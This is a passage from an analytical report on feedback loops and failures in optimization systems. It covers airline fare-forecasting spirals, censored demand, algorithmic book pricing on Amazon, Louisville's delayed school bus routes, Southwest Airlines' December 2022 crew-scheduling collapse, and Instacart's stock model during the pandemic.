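A travel agency found that its corporate clients' average fares in the last week of January 2005 were 15% lower than in the same week a year before at American and Continental, but only 2% lower at Northwest (Business Travel News' *Fare Hikes Follow Airfare Reform*). Delta's finance chief expected the new fares to reduce revenue for the year (Business Travel News' *Airlines Post More Losses*). Delta later said that the fares had attracted fewer extra passengers than expected but had also reduced revenue per passenger by less than expected, so revenue was on plan (Business Travel News' *Fares Fuel Merger Talk Color Air Earnings Week*).

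Accounts of Delta's earlier trial in Cincinnati differ. Traffic there rose 30%, and a Delta executive told FlightGlobal that revenue had risen too, but would not say by how much. Aviation Strategy inferred that the trial had lost a tolerable amount of money. U.S. Department of Transportation figures do not show whether the fare cuts raised or lowered airlines' revenue. Major airlines' operating revenue rose from $117.1 billion in 2004 to $130.2 billion in 2005, but these totals cover their whole business, and revenue might have risen further without the fare cuts.

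None of these figures measures the spiral, because revenue per passenger falls when an airline cuts its fares and drops its restrictions, even if its software works perfectly, as in the drop from $32,000 to $24,000 in the example. Isolating the spiral would require comparing two similar sets of flights with the same fares, only one of which used a forecast that allowed for passengers trading down.

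*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence from the pricing code, forecasts and bookings of a large US airline. The data cover 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes over two years. The airline had used EMSRb for more than 25 years. Its analysts routinely raised the demand estimates before entering them, so the forecasts were too high for 93% of flights.

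The raised forecasts may have been a way to work around the flaw that Cooper and colleagues describe. In the 100-seat example, an analyst who raised each forecast by two-thirds would still protect 60 seats after seeing 36 sales. Revenue would stay at $22,400 instead of falling towards $20,000, though still below the possible $24,000. Rewarding analysts for accurate forecasts would remove this safeguard.

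Hortaçsu and colleagues used their own estimates of demand to simulate the airline's revenue. Making the forecasts less biased, with everything else unchanged, did not increase revenue, but overstating demand by 100% increased it by about 1%. The study is good evidence that an airline could gain from inflated forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the analysts inflated them for that reason because, as the researchers note, overconfidence could also explain their behaviour.

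Inflating forecasts is not a safe general remedy. In the simulations of *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019), when demand turned out higher than forecast, correcting the forecast upwards reduced revenue under EMSRb compared with leaving it too low.

### Forecasting what passengers would pay

Researchers and airlines responded by forecasting how much passengers would pay, not just which tickets they bought. An MIT lecture describes three of these methods. One is Q-forecasting, named after a booking code for the cheapest fare. It estimates how many people would buy at the lowest price and what share of them would "sell up" to each higher price. In the example, it would forecast 100 travellers at $200 and 60 at $400. If the airline refused a traveller the $200 fare, it would then expect to earn $240 on average (60% of $400), which is more than $200, so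 it should stop selling the lower fare.

Hybrid forecasting applies this method only to passengers who look for the lowest price, and keeps the traditional forecast for those who want a particular kind of ticket, such as a refundable one. This suits an airline whose planes carry passengers from both restricted and unrestricted markets.

Fare adjustment changes the fares that the optimizer works with. Opening the low fare to everyone in the example adds 40 sales but reduces total revenue from $24,000 to $20,000. Each extra sale therefore brings in

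$\frac{20{,}000 - 24{,}000}{100 - 60} = -100$

dollars. The optimizer treats the $200 ticket as worth minus $100 and stops selling it, while passengers still see the ordinary price.

Seven large international airlines funded the MIT simulator in which researchers developed or tested these methods. The simulated results were promising, but the methods depend on a good estimate of the sell-up rate, the share of passengers who will buy a higher fare if the low one is closed. Eijken tested an older version of EMSRb that allows for sell-up. At an assumed sell-up rate of 50%, all three forecasting methods still spiralled down. At 70%, one held roughly steady and another began to protect more seats. Airlines may not be able to estimate the right rate from past sales alone, because sales records don't show whether passengers who bought a $200 ticket would have paid $400. Some airlines have found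 the rate by closing the low fare at random and watching what customers do.

Lufthansa took a simpler approach. After removing restrictions in late 2002, it usually stopped selling its cheapest fares seven days before departure, which partly restored the old separation by booking date. Its head of revenue management told FlightGlobal that average revenue per passenger-kilometre in Europe had fallen slightly while passenger volumes had risen.

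### Empty shelves

The airline in the example recorded its passengers but misjudged what they would have paid. A shop may have no record of some customers, because people who find an empty shelf often leave without telling anyone. Its sales data then omit what those customers would have bought if it had been in stock, which is called censored demand.

Suppose a shop's customers want 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the other half. The shop stocks 100, the average demand, and records sales of 80 on quiet days and 100 on busy ones. Those sales average 90, so it stocks 90. It then records sales of 80 and 90, and cuts its order to 85. The order keeps falling towards 80, where the shop sells out every day and misses 40 sales on each busy day.

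*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulated this problem with exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent sales more weight. When the method treated sales as demand, stock levels fell after each shortage and lost sales accumulated. The paper calls this policy unrealistic because a stock manager would notice and correct the forecast by hand, but a shop that has automated thousands of orders may have nobody checking each one closely.

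The remedy is to record when the shelf was empty. If a shop sold 100 units on such a day, demand was at least 100. A statistical method can estimate how far demand probably exceeded sales, recalculate average demand, and repeat the two steps until the estimate stops changing. *Coupled Supply and Demand Forecasting in Platform Accommodation Markets* (2026) lists this among the standard techniques for hotels, which know how many rooms they have. The task is harder for an online holiday-home platform, which must also estimate how many homes will be available, because owners offer more or fewer depending on the demand they expect.

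If the shop has never stocked more than 100 loaves, no calculation can fully recover busy-day demand from its sales records, which are the same whether customers want 120 loaves or 200. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) quantifies how much information such stock limits destroy and proposes an ordering rule designed to perform well under any pattern of demand that fits the data. The shop could measure demand directly by stocking extra bread for a few days, though some would be wasted.

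Airlines also face censored demand when a fare or a whole flight sells out. According to McGill and van Ryzin, airlines had used a correction formula for many years by 1999, and *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) still describes censoring as a complication in airline forecasting. But correcting for it does not stop the spiral-down effect. In Eijken's 60-seat example, the airline observes every traveller, and revenue still falls by three-quarters.

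### Incomplete learning

A seller can also settle on the wrong price when its data cover every customer. Suppose daily sales of a product are 120 minus the price in dollars. The best price is $60, which earns $3,600 a day. The seller believes that sales are 160 minus twice the price, which would make $40 the best price. At $40 the seller expects to sell 80 and does sell 80, so the data seem to confirm the belief. The seller keeps charging $40 and earning $3,200 a day. Charging $50 for a day would reveal the mistake, because the seller would expect 60 sales and get 70.

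Economists call this incomplete learning. A system that always charges the price it currently estimates to be best may vary the price so little that its estimates never converge on the true values, however much data it collects. The seller's belief is then performatively stable, to use the term from the first section, but not optimal.

In *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022), Gatti Pinheiro, Defoin-Platel and Regin studied the problem for Amadeus, a supplier of airline software. They simulated an airline with unlimited seats, ten possible fares from $50 to $230 and an average of only four potential customers per flight. The airline did not know how sensitive customers were to price. On a scale where random pricing scores 0% and perfect knowledge of demand scores 100%, a system that always charged the fare it estimated to be best scored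 71%. In one case the best fare was $110, but 38% of the time the system charged $90 or less.

Their alternative chooses prices $f$ that score well on a combined objective:

$U(f) = R(f) - \eta \, \sigma(f)/\phi$

$R$ is expected revenue, $\phi$ is the estimated price sensitivity, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about $\phi$ that would remain after charging $f$, and $\eta$ sets how much the airline will pay to learn. The score rose to 78% with the best setting of $\eta$, but fell again with a much higher setting because the airline spent too much on experiments. An earlier method, controlled variance pricing, forbids prices too close to the average of past prices and narrows the forbidden range as data accumulate.

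These gains come from a simulation in which demand never changed and the airline knew how many customers to expect. It is unclear how much of the seven-point gain would remain on real flights with limited seats.

### The $23 million book about flies

Two sellers can create a feedback loop without forecasting demand. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

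Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$

A price that rises 27% a day doubles in just under three days. On the second day of Eisen's observations, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds multiplied it by about 6.7, to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Even from $135, the two rules would reach that peak in about 51 days.

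Each rule made some sense on its own. A seller who undercuts the competition by a fraction of a per cent appears first in a list sorted by price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. But each rule used the other seller's price as a guide to the market, when that price was mostly a copy of its own price from the day before. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product of the two factors would have been just under one, and both prices would have fallen slowly. A maximum price in either rule would also have stopped the climb.

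The sellers probably lost little more than the chance to sell one book. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Nobody seems to have changed the pricing rules. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19 (Anderson, 2011, *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*).

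## Why did optimized school bus routes in Louisville run late?

The timetable for Louisville's school buses depended on fixed times for stops and boarding, and some of those times were initially guesses. The buses ran late without any feedback loop like the one in airline seat control.

On 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year, Louisville's school district, Jefferson County Public Schools, switched to bus routes planned by AlphaRoute, a company in Waltham, Massachusetts. Buses missed some pupils in the morning, and others did not get home until nearly 10 p.m. (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*). The district closed its schools for more than a week afterward. AlphaRoute had used an optimizer to plan the routes, but it denied reports that it had used artificial intelligence (WHAS11, *AlphaRoute, the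 consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*). The fullest account is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit by Prismatic Services that the district commissioned.

### Three runs per bus

The district was short of drivers. In 2021–22 it ran about 770 routes, each of which was one driver's work for the day. To cover every school, it also relied on 308 double runs, in which a bus drops off one group of pupils and goes back for another. By the end of the next school year it had 731 routes, and staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August 2023.

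Staggered start times let each driver make more runs. A bus can usually make only one run before the bell if every school opens at 8:00, but it can serve three schools if they open at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40. Each group of schools with the same start time is called a tier. Louisville had two tiers. AlphaRoute's plan had three main tiers and six smaller ones, and it needed only 567 buses. Most buses made three runs each morning, and more than half made at least four each afternoon.

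The drawback is that a bus that finishes one run late starts the next one late. Let $D_k$ be the number of minutes a bus is behind schedule when it reaches its $k$th school, with $D_0 = 0$. Then

$D_k = \max(0,\ D_{k-1} - s_k) + e_k$

where $s_k$ is the spare time before run $k$ and $e_k$ is how much longer that run takes than planned. If every run takes 10 minutes too long and there is no spare time, the bus reaches its three schools 10, 20 and 30 minutes behind schedule. With 10 spare minutes between runs, it is 10 minutes behind at each school and the delay stops growing.

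Minimizing the number of buses tends to remove this spare time, because a bus that waits between runs could be carrying pupils to another school. The district had asked for more efficiency so that teenagers could start later, buses would be less crowded and rides would be shorter. AlphaRoute's note beside that request began with reducing the number of buses. The plan treated punctuality as a constraint, under which a bus should reach school a set number of minutes before the bell. Such a constraint keeps pupils from arriving late only if the times used to check it are realistic.

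### Guesses in a spreadsheet

AlphaRoute collected the district's requirements in a spreadsheet and later added its own notes. Prismatic Services reproduces both:

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
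| Wait at school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |

The district wrote the question marks itself, probably because whoever filled in the form did not know which figures the district was using. In its notes, AlphaRoute shortened all five of the times. But one other change, lowering the number of pupils per bus from 66 to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools, made it harder to save buses.

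Suppose a run has 12 stops and 50 pupils. With the district's figures, stopping and boarding take

$12 \times 60 + 50 \times 10 = 1{,}220 \text{ seconds}$

or about 20 minutes. AlphaRoute's figures halve that to about 10 minutes. Over three runs, the timetable loses 30 minutes. If the district's figures were right and the bus had no spare time, its morning would go like this:

| School opens | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes after the bell |
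|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:45 | 5 |
| 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:55 | 15 |
| 9:40 | 9:35 | 10:05 | 25 |

Scheduling the bus to arrive 15 minutes before the bell would have got it to the first school on time, but it would still have been 5 minutes late at the second and 15 minutes late at the third. Planning an early arrival helps the pupils on that run, but delays carry over to later runs unless the schedule includes spare time between them.

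The number of stops in the example is realistic, since the plan averaged roughly 11 per morning run. The average load was smaller than in the example, at about 34 pupils by the drivers' counts that December, which would reduce the difference to about eight minutes a run.

The spreadsheet does not prove that the final routes used AlphaRoute's shorter times, and the district never received a summary that would have let it check. It is also unclear whether the district's figures were better, since 60 seconds was another guess. Timing a few ordinary buses would have helped settle both questions.

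The optimizer's curse applies here too. Runs whose times are underestimated are the easiest to fit between one school bell and the next, so the busiest bus schedules will tend to contain the most optimistic estimates.

### Lateness in the plan itself

Some of the lateness was built into the timetable. The plan let buses arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal, down from 55 the year before. Some district staff had understood this allowance as an exception, but AlphaRoute applied it widely. The plan also assigned some buses to several schools with the same bell time. Bus 1332 had to reach three schools that all opened at 7:40, and auditors later saw it leave one of them at 6:50. In the afternoon, a bus serving two schools that close at the same time must be late for one of them.

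The routes were also hard to drive. Prismatic Services estimated that at least 80% were "un-mirrored", meaning that a bus's afternoon run did not simply reverse its morning run. Drivers therefore had to learn more roads, and a pupil's morning and afternoon stops could be assigned to different compounds, the yards from which the district runs its buses. AlphaRoute said that mirroring would require 10% more buses but gave the auditors no evidence for the figure. The instructions for a route grew from about 12 pages to more than 30, yet omitted directions from the compound to the first stop.

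The people most likely to notice these problems saw the routes last. The district's transportation director asked to join the planning team, but the district refused. The compounds' coordinators could not examine the routes until mid-July, and then worked 35 days without a break to fix them.

Warnings came from several directions:

- In a later survey, 77% of principals said they had many concerns when they first saw their routes. One principal team pointed out that buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, and the central office essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school."
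- The president of the drivers' union, John Stovall, said that drivers had told officials the routes would cause trouble, according to Louisville Public Media (2023).
- Parents complained about unsafe or missing stops, as WDRB reported.
- Several days before opening, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

The list is the most revealing because it came from inside the district. District leaders started the new routes despite having a forecast of widespread lateness.

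### What the GPS recorded

On 9 August, 68% of the morning arrivals with GPS data came after the bell. Lateness was worse in the later tiers:

| Main morning tier | Arrivals after the bell |
|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 82% |

Some of these arrivals may have been wrongly recorded as late because the district had not properly marked the school zones in its GPS software. Another 225 of the 2,079 expected arrivals have no data. Compounding delays could explain the rise from tier to tier, but not the 45% in the first main tier, where most buses were on their first run. Those runs must have been late for other reasons, such as unrealistic times, unfamiliar roads or stops added at the last minute.

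In the afternoon, 57% of arrivals came after dismissal, and 16% came more than 45 minutes after it. Some of that lateness was planned.

Buses kept running late for months, so first-day confusion cannot be the whole explanation. In a survey from December 2023 to early January, 56% of principals in the earliest group of schools said their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with 3% in the middle group and none in the latest. The second part of the audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and Transportation Activities*, describes visits to nine schools in spring 2024, when drivers had been practising the routes for more than eight months. At six of the schools, at least one bus arrived after the start of school.

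The district's buses also drove farther, although AlphaRoute had changed the afternoon runs partly to reduce mileage. They covered 999,211 miles in December 2023, 45% more than the 687,411 miles of December 2022, and both months had 16 school days. Prismatic Services suspects that the un-mirrored runs and the reduced use of depots both contributed. At a depot, pupils from one neighbourhood change to buses for different schools, so each school does not need its own bus in every neighbourhood. Perhaps 50% to 70% of runs had used depots before, but fewer than 20% did under the new plan. The new school-choice rules probably added some miles too, so the software may not be responsible for the full increase.

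### The 5,000 added stops

AlphaRoute blamed changes that the district made after delivery. The district had increased the number of stops by 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute said that on some routes, nobody had added the extra travel time or rescheduled the same bus's later runs. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, agreed that the district had failed to allow enough time. Loller and colleagues quote him as saying, "We do not have room for error now."

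Prismatic Services replied that the district had to add many of those stops because AlphaRoute's routes were incomplete. It said the routes left out most of two schools, some daycare centres and about 1,500 "grandfathered" pupils, who were staying at their old schools under the new school-choice plan. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, called the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and told Louisville Public Media that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

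The auditors' estimates of the necessary corrections add up to 5,018 stops, which seems suspiciously close to the number added. The auditors assumed that each grandfathered pupil needed a separate new stop in both directions, although the original plan had nearly four eligible pupils for each stop. Their estimates also leave almost no stops for new arrivals, even though the district approved nearly a third of its school-choice applications in July and August. AlphaRoute probably left pupils out, but some of the added stops must have been for pupils whose schools or addresses had changed.

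The extra stops alone probably do not explain the lateness. About 2,500 of them were in the morning, an average of 1.7 per run. If each added two minutes, including the detour, a bus would be about 10 minutes behind by its third school. The shorter times scheduled for stopping and boarding could have put it up to 30 minutes behind. But the extra stops were not spread evenly, so they may have been the main problem on some routes.

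The two sides also disagree about who delayed the planning. The district had expected routes for review in March and May, and Prismatic Services says the final ones arrived on 17 July. Hanlon says that AlphaRoute delivered a final plan in May, and that the district then asked for another and did not send the data until mid-June. Emails support the June date. Prismatic Services' founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the May files were incomplete and were only for checking where the stops were (Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024)).

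AlphaRoute also accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest because Prismatic advises school districts on start times and bus routes. Prieto replied that her company sells no algorithms or routing software. The objection is a reason to treat the auditors' estimates with care, but it matters less for the GPS records, mileage and spreadsheet, which came from the district.

Few of the district's objections concern why the buses ran late. Its managers accepted 16 of 17 recommendations and mainly disputed what Prieto had told the school board, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. The relevant dispute is over Prieto's statement that the district was short only 17 drivers, which its chief operations officer, Rob Fulk, called "patently false". If the shortage was much larger, missing drivers may have caused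 more of the lateness that winter and the routes less.

### What would have happened without the new routes?

Two other reforms began on the same day. The first was a school-choice plan that let families in western Louisville choose between a school near home and one farther away. Because grandfathered pupils could stay at their current schools, buses had to serve both the old and new school boundaries. Staff expected this to require 100 to 125 extra routes. The second reform was new start times, which AlphaRoute had designed together with the routes, so they are part of the plan examined here.

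If the district had kept its old routes and still introduced school choice, it would have needed about 840 routes but had only about 550 drivers, leaving roughly a third of the routes without a driver of their own. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2023) that even the year before, 20 to 40 drivers had to cover a second route on any given day, which made pupils late.

Comparisons with that year therefore exaggerate the harm done by the new routes. In the winter survey, 76% of principals said that bus transportation had become worse. Parent satisfaction fell from 48% to 26%. Opinion in both groups would probably have worsened under the old routes too. Punctuality cannot be compared precisely because the district did not systematically track it.

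By a rough estimate, a third of buses would have been late on the first day if every route without a driver had waited for someone to finish another route. GPS recorded 68% of arrivals as late. The difference suggests that the new plan made the first day worse, though delays could also have spread under the old routes. It is less certain whether the plan made the rest of the year worse.

The district might also have used fewer buses without making the timetable so tight. It planned for the 62,702 pupils who were eligible to ride, but drivers counted only 51,109 on a typical morning in December 2023. The district did not regularly count riders, and one of its leaders told Prismatic Services that it relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data only in June 2023, after the start times were set. With 60 pupils on each run, the roughly 11,600 pupils who did not ride would have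 filled about 190 runs, or about 60 buses making three runs each. The actual reduction would have been smaller because the empty seats were spread across many runs and because some families had probably stopped using the buses by December.

Anne Arundel County in Maryland has about as many eligible pupils as Louisville, but it used 519 buses and only three start times. It counts its riders and assigns more pupils to a bus than it has seats, because some never turn up. Prismatic Services had worked on the county's bus system, so it had a reason to present it favorably.

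The next school year is not a clean comparison either. The district planned its own routes, moved back towards mirrored runs and let drivers practise before opening day, according to Jefferson County Public Schools' *Management Response* (2024). It also added no new stops for about three weeks around the start of school. But it cut buses to magnet schools, which draw pupils from across the district, so any improvement could have come from carrying fewer pupils.

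### Earlier trouble in Ohio

Columbus, Ohio, began using AlphaRoute's routes in autumn 2022 under a three-year, $1.6 million contract. The district found that it could not make changes quickly with the software and returned to its previous system midyear. About 35,000 pupils got new routes after the winter break, WCBE reported in *Columbus school board say transportation woes are symptoms of bigger issues* (2022). The district blamed both the software and a shortage of drivers. Cincinnati told Loller and colleagues that it had hired AlphaRoute in April 2022 for $150,000, was dissatisfied with the results, and had to redo its routes and inspect every stop.

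In Columbus, as in Louisville, a short-staffed district struggled to adapt optimized routes when circumstances changed. No stopping times have been published for Columbus or Cincinnati, so it is unclear whether their plans were as optimistic as Louisville's. Districts also tend to hire a routing company when their bus service is already in trouble, so a run of bad results is weaker evidence against the companies than it looks.

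An earlier project in Boston had gone better. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including one who later co-founded AlphaRoute, helped the city cut 50 buses and save $5 million, according to news reports at the time. The city's transportation officials checked and adjusted the routes before using them.

Prismatic Services criticizes Louisville for not checking AlphaRoute's references. The trouble in Columbus, Ohio, began after Louisville's district signed its first contract in June 2021, so a check at that time could not have revealed it. But in November 2022, four months before Louisville's school board approved the new start times, Columbus announced that it would return to its old software.

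## What happens when inputs or conditions differ from those a system was built for?

Louisville's optimized bus routes ran late from their first day, but other optimization systems work well for years and then fail within days. The cause can be distribution shift or an input fault, such as a record that was correct when someone entered it but has since gone out of date.

Outdated records played a large part in the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule at Christmas 2022. Southwest cancelled about 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December, disrupting travel for nearly two million people. The airline estimated the cost at about $800 million.

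### Two programs for one schedule

When a storm closes an airport, an airline has to make new plans for its aircraft and its crews. Southwest used a separate program for each. According to Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*, the airline's dispatch supervisors built the aircraft program themselves and named it Baker after a late colleague, Mike Baker. It uses FICO's optimization software to look for the best changes to the routes of planes and passengers. FICO announced in 2016 that the airline's punctuality on disrupted days was 10–15% higher than in similar events before the Baker project.

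For crew scheduling, Southwest used a GE Digital product that its staff called SkySolver. Southwest's pilots and flight attendants generally work three-day trips that start and end at one of 11 bases. If Southwest cancels one of their flights, SkySolver repairs their individual schedules. It also finds crews for flights that lack them by reassigning people or calling in reserves.

Southwest's Baker program took little account of crews. Suppose the airline can fly only one of two planes, and the plane in Denver has a crew but the plane in Dallas does not. A program that considers only planes and passengers might keep the Dallas flight because it has more passengers, and cancel the Denver one. The airline then loses both flights, because the Dallas plane has no crew. This is objective misspecification, since the program leaves out a condition that every flight must meet.

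Casey Murray, then president of the Southwest pilots' union, told the U.S. Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023) that this happened on a large scale. He said that Baker's recovery plan of 23 December was ineffective because it did not match the crews available, and that SkySolver's solutions could contradict it. An airline can avoid such conflicts by optimizing aircraft, crews and passengers jointly. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies et al., 2026) describes a system that does this and is in daily use at Swiss International Air Lines.

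### How the crew records fell behind

Southwest cancelled some flights in advance, as it does before any large storm, but the cold and wind were worse than forecast. It then had to cancel almost every flight in Denver from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and at Chicago Midway from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December. These were its two largest stations, and a quarter of its crews were based there, according to Andrew Watterson, then the airline's chief operating officer, in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). Because crews could not start their trips, later flights across the country were short of crew.

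Many of the new cancellations came shortly before departure. This mattered because SkySolver could repair a crew member's schedule only until that person's next assignment began, Watterson said on a January 2023 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *西南航空 (LUV) 2022 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. After that, a human scheduler had to correct the record before SkySolver could assign the person to another flight.

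A simple calculation shows how quickly this limit can turn a delay into a collapse. Suppose cancellations disrupt 100 crew assignments an hour and the schedulers, with SkySolver's help, repair 80. The backlog grows by 20 an hour, so after $t$ hours a newly disrupted assignment has to wait

$\frac{20t}{80} = \frac{t}{4} \text{ hours}$

In a hypothetical example, cancellations disrupt 100 crew assignments an hour and the software repairs 80, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After eight hours, the wait for a repair reaches two hours. If crews' next assignments begin two hours after a cancellation, the software's repairs then come too late to be useful. If schedulers can repair only 20 assignments an hour by hand, the backlog starts growing by 80 an hour. If the airline cancels flights a day ahead, however, the wait can reach 24 hours before the software fails, which would take four days at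 the same rates. The same software could therefore cope with many cancellations made in advance but not with late ones.

Correcting the records by hand was slow because Southwest often did not know where its crews were. Some crew members posted screenshots showing they had been on hold to the scheduling department for eight hours or more, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022). Planes waiting at gates for crews also threatened to block arriving flights, so Southwest cancelled more flights to clear the airports. Each round of cancellations undid the crew plans that schedulers had just made and put more crew records out of date, creating a feedback loop.

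On 26 December, Southwest decided to break the loop by cutting about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. With only about 1,500 flights a day, schedulers had fewer new changes to handle and could catch up. The airline returned to a nearly normal schedule on 30 December.

### Did the software make the disruption worse?

Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that more than 13,000 of the cancellations came between 24 and 29 December, after the storm had passed. Southwest deliberately cut roughly 7,500 of these flights, an estimate based on its normal holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day, so not all the cancellations resulted directly from the software's failure. But the airline probably would not have needed to make that cut if it had known where its crews were.

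The union and the company disagree about the cause. Murray blamed poor preparation for the storm, outdated crew scheduling and managers who had ignored years of warnings. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said that the technology had worked as designed but had never had to handle so many changes. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed and still be inadequate. On 26 December, Watterson told employees that the airline had aircraft available but that its technology could not match crews to them. In February, however, he told the Senate that the root cause was that winter operations lacked resilience, with too little de-icing equipment, for example.

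Both witnesses had something to gain. The pilots' union was in mediation with Southwest over a new contract, and the Department of Transportation was investigating whether the airline had sold an unrealistic schedule.

Murray cites the union's count of 517 empty flights, many of them on routes where Southwest had cancelled passenger flights. Southwest says it moved empty planes to get aircraft and crews back into position. Even if each empty flight could have replaced a cancelled one, together they would have made up for only 3% of the cancellations.

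The figures on crews are stronger evidence. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were "deadheading", or travelling as passengers to reach another flight or base, and one pilot did nothing else for five days. Some deadheading is necessary in any recovery, though, and the union's figures do not separate trips that SkySolver chose from those that schedulers arranged by hand. Murray also says that nearly all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned, but the records were out of date, so an assigned pilot may have been stuck in another city.

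According to Murray, other airlines used the same crew product during the storm "without issue". Watterson confirmed that other airlines use it, and said they had never asked GE Digital to fix the gap either. This suggests that SkySolver alone did not cause the collapse, but the other airlines may never have fallen far enough behind to encounter the gap. When a reporter asked whether Southwest had made more late cancellations than its rivals, Watterson said he had not yet made the comparison (Insider Monkey's *Southwest Airlines Co. (NYSE:LUV) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Other airlines' experience with SkySolver is also not evidence about Baker, which Southwest had built for itself.

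In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in public flight data. Airlines do not publish where their planes spend the night, so the researchers inferred it from departures and arrivals on the first four days. They found a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the planes bound for them passed through Denver or Chicago Midway.

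This complicates Watterson's claim that moving aircraft never presented an unsolvable problem, although a shortage is not necessarily unsolvable. The model covers planes and delays but not crews, so it cannot distinguish a plane held up by snow from one parked for lack of pilots.

SkySolver probably neither relieved the disruption nor worsened it much. Without it, the schedulers would have worked by hand from the start, as they were doing by Christmas anyway. Baker is more likely to have made things worse, by keeping flights that had no crew and cancelling flights that had one. The detailed claim comes from the union, but it is supported by one of Southwest's own remedies, a planned group in its control centre to bring crew data into decisions about cancellations. Settling the question would require a log of Baker's recommendations and the true location of each crew at the time.

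### Southwest's recovery

GE Digital wrote an upgrade that could work through a backlog of broken crew schedules. Watterson told senators on 9 February 2023 that it would go live the next day (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, hearing transcript, 2023). Southwest Airlines (2023) later confirmed that it had installed the upgrade. The airline also trained extra staff to help the schedulers in a crisis, set clearer thresholds for raising the alarm and bought more de-icing trucks.

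Southwest had already had a warning from a smaller failure in October 2021, when storms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost the airline $75 million. Murray attributes that failure to crew scheduling too. Southwest could have used records from that weekend to run a stress test with more late cancellations.

By late 2025 Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including new optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. In the first nine months of that year it ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025). The department credited the investment and waived the last $11 million of a penalty over the airline's treatment of passengers. The rankings are only weak evidence that the new software works. The 2022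 figures include the Christmas cancellations, so avoiding another collapse would have been enough to improve the rankings. Southwest also spent many times as much on other parts of its operation.

### Instacart and the rush for groceries

Conditions changed after Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, built a model to predict whether products would be in stock. Instacart's workers, called shoppers, pick up customers' orders in ordinary stores. The company usually cannot see the shelves, so the model bases its predictions largely on which items shoppers have recently found. If a product is unlikely to be there, the app prompts the customer to choose a replacement.

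In March 2020 people began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitizer and staple foods. Instacart's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, according to Vanian (2020) in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. The measure appears to depend on how many items shoppers found, so emptier shelves may explain part of the fall. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf separately described a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found.

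The model had learned from about 30 days of data, most of which came from before the rush. Suppose shoppers used to find a product 95% of the time and now find it only 40% of the time. If the forecast is a plain average of past days, it adjusts as follows:

| Days since the change | 30-day average | 7-day average | 3-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 87% | 77% |
| 3 | 90% | 71% | 40% |
| 7 | 82% | 40% | 40% |

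A week after conditions change, a forecast based on the previous 30 days is still twice the true figure. But a shorter window makes forecasts less accurate in calmer times because it contains less data. With ten reports a day, the standard error of a 40% estimate is about 3 percentage points over 30 days and 9 points over three. Instacart accepted the larger error and cut its window to a week, and in some cases to three days.

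The model also relied on outdated records. Instacart later acknowledged that reports from stores took several hours to reach it. A shelf of flour could empty in that time. Instacart began updating its predictions every hour instead of every two or three, and eventually rebuilt the system that delivered the data. By June 2020 the accuracy measure was back to about 85%, though restocked shelves may have helped.

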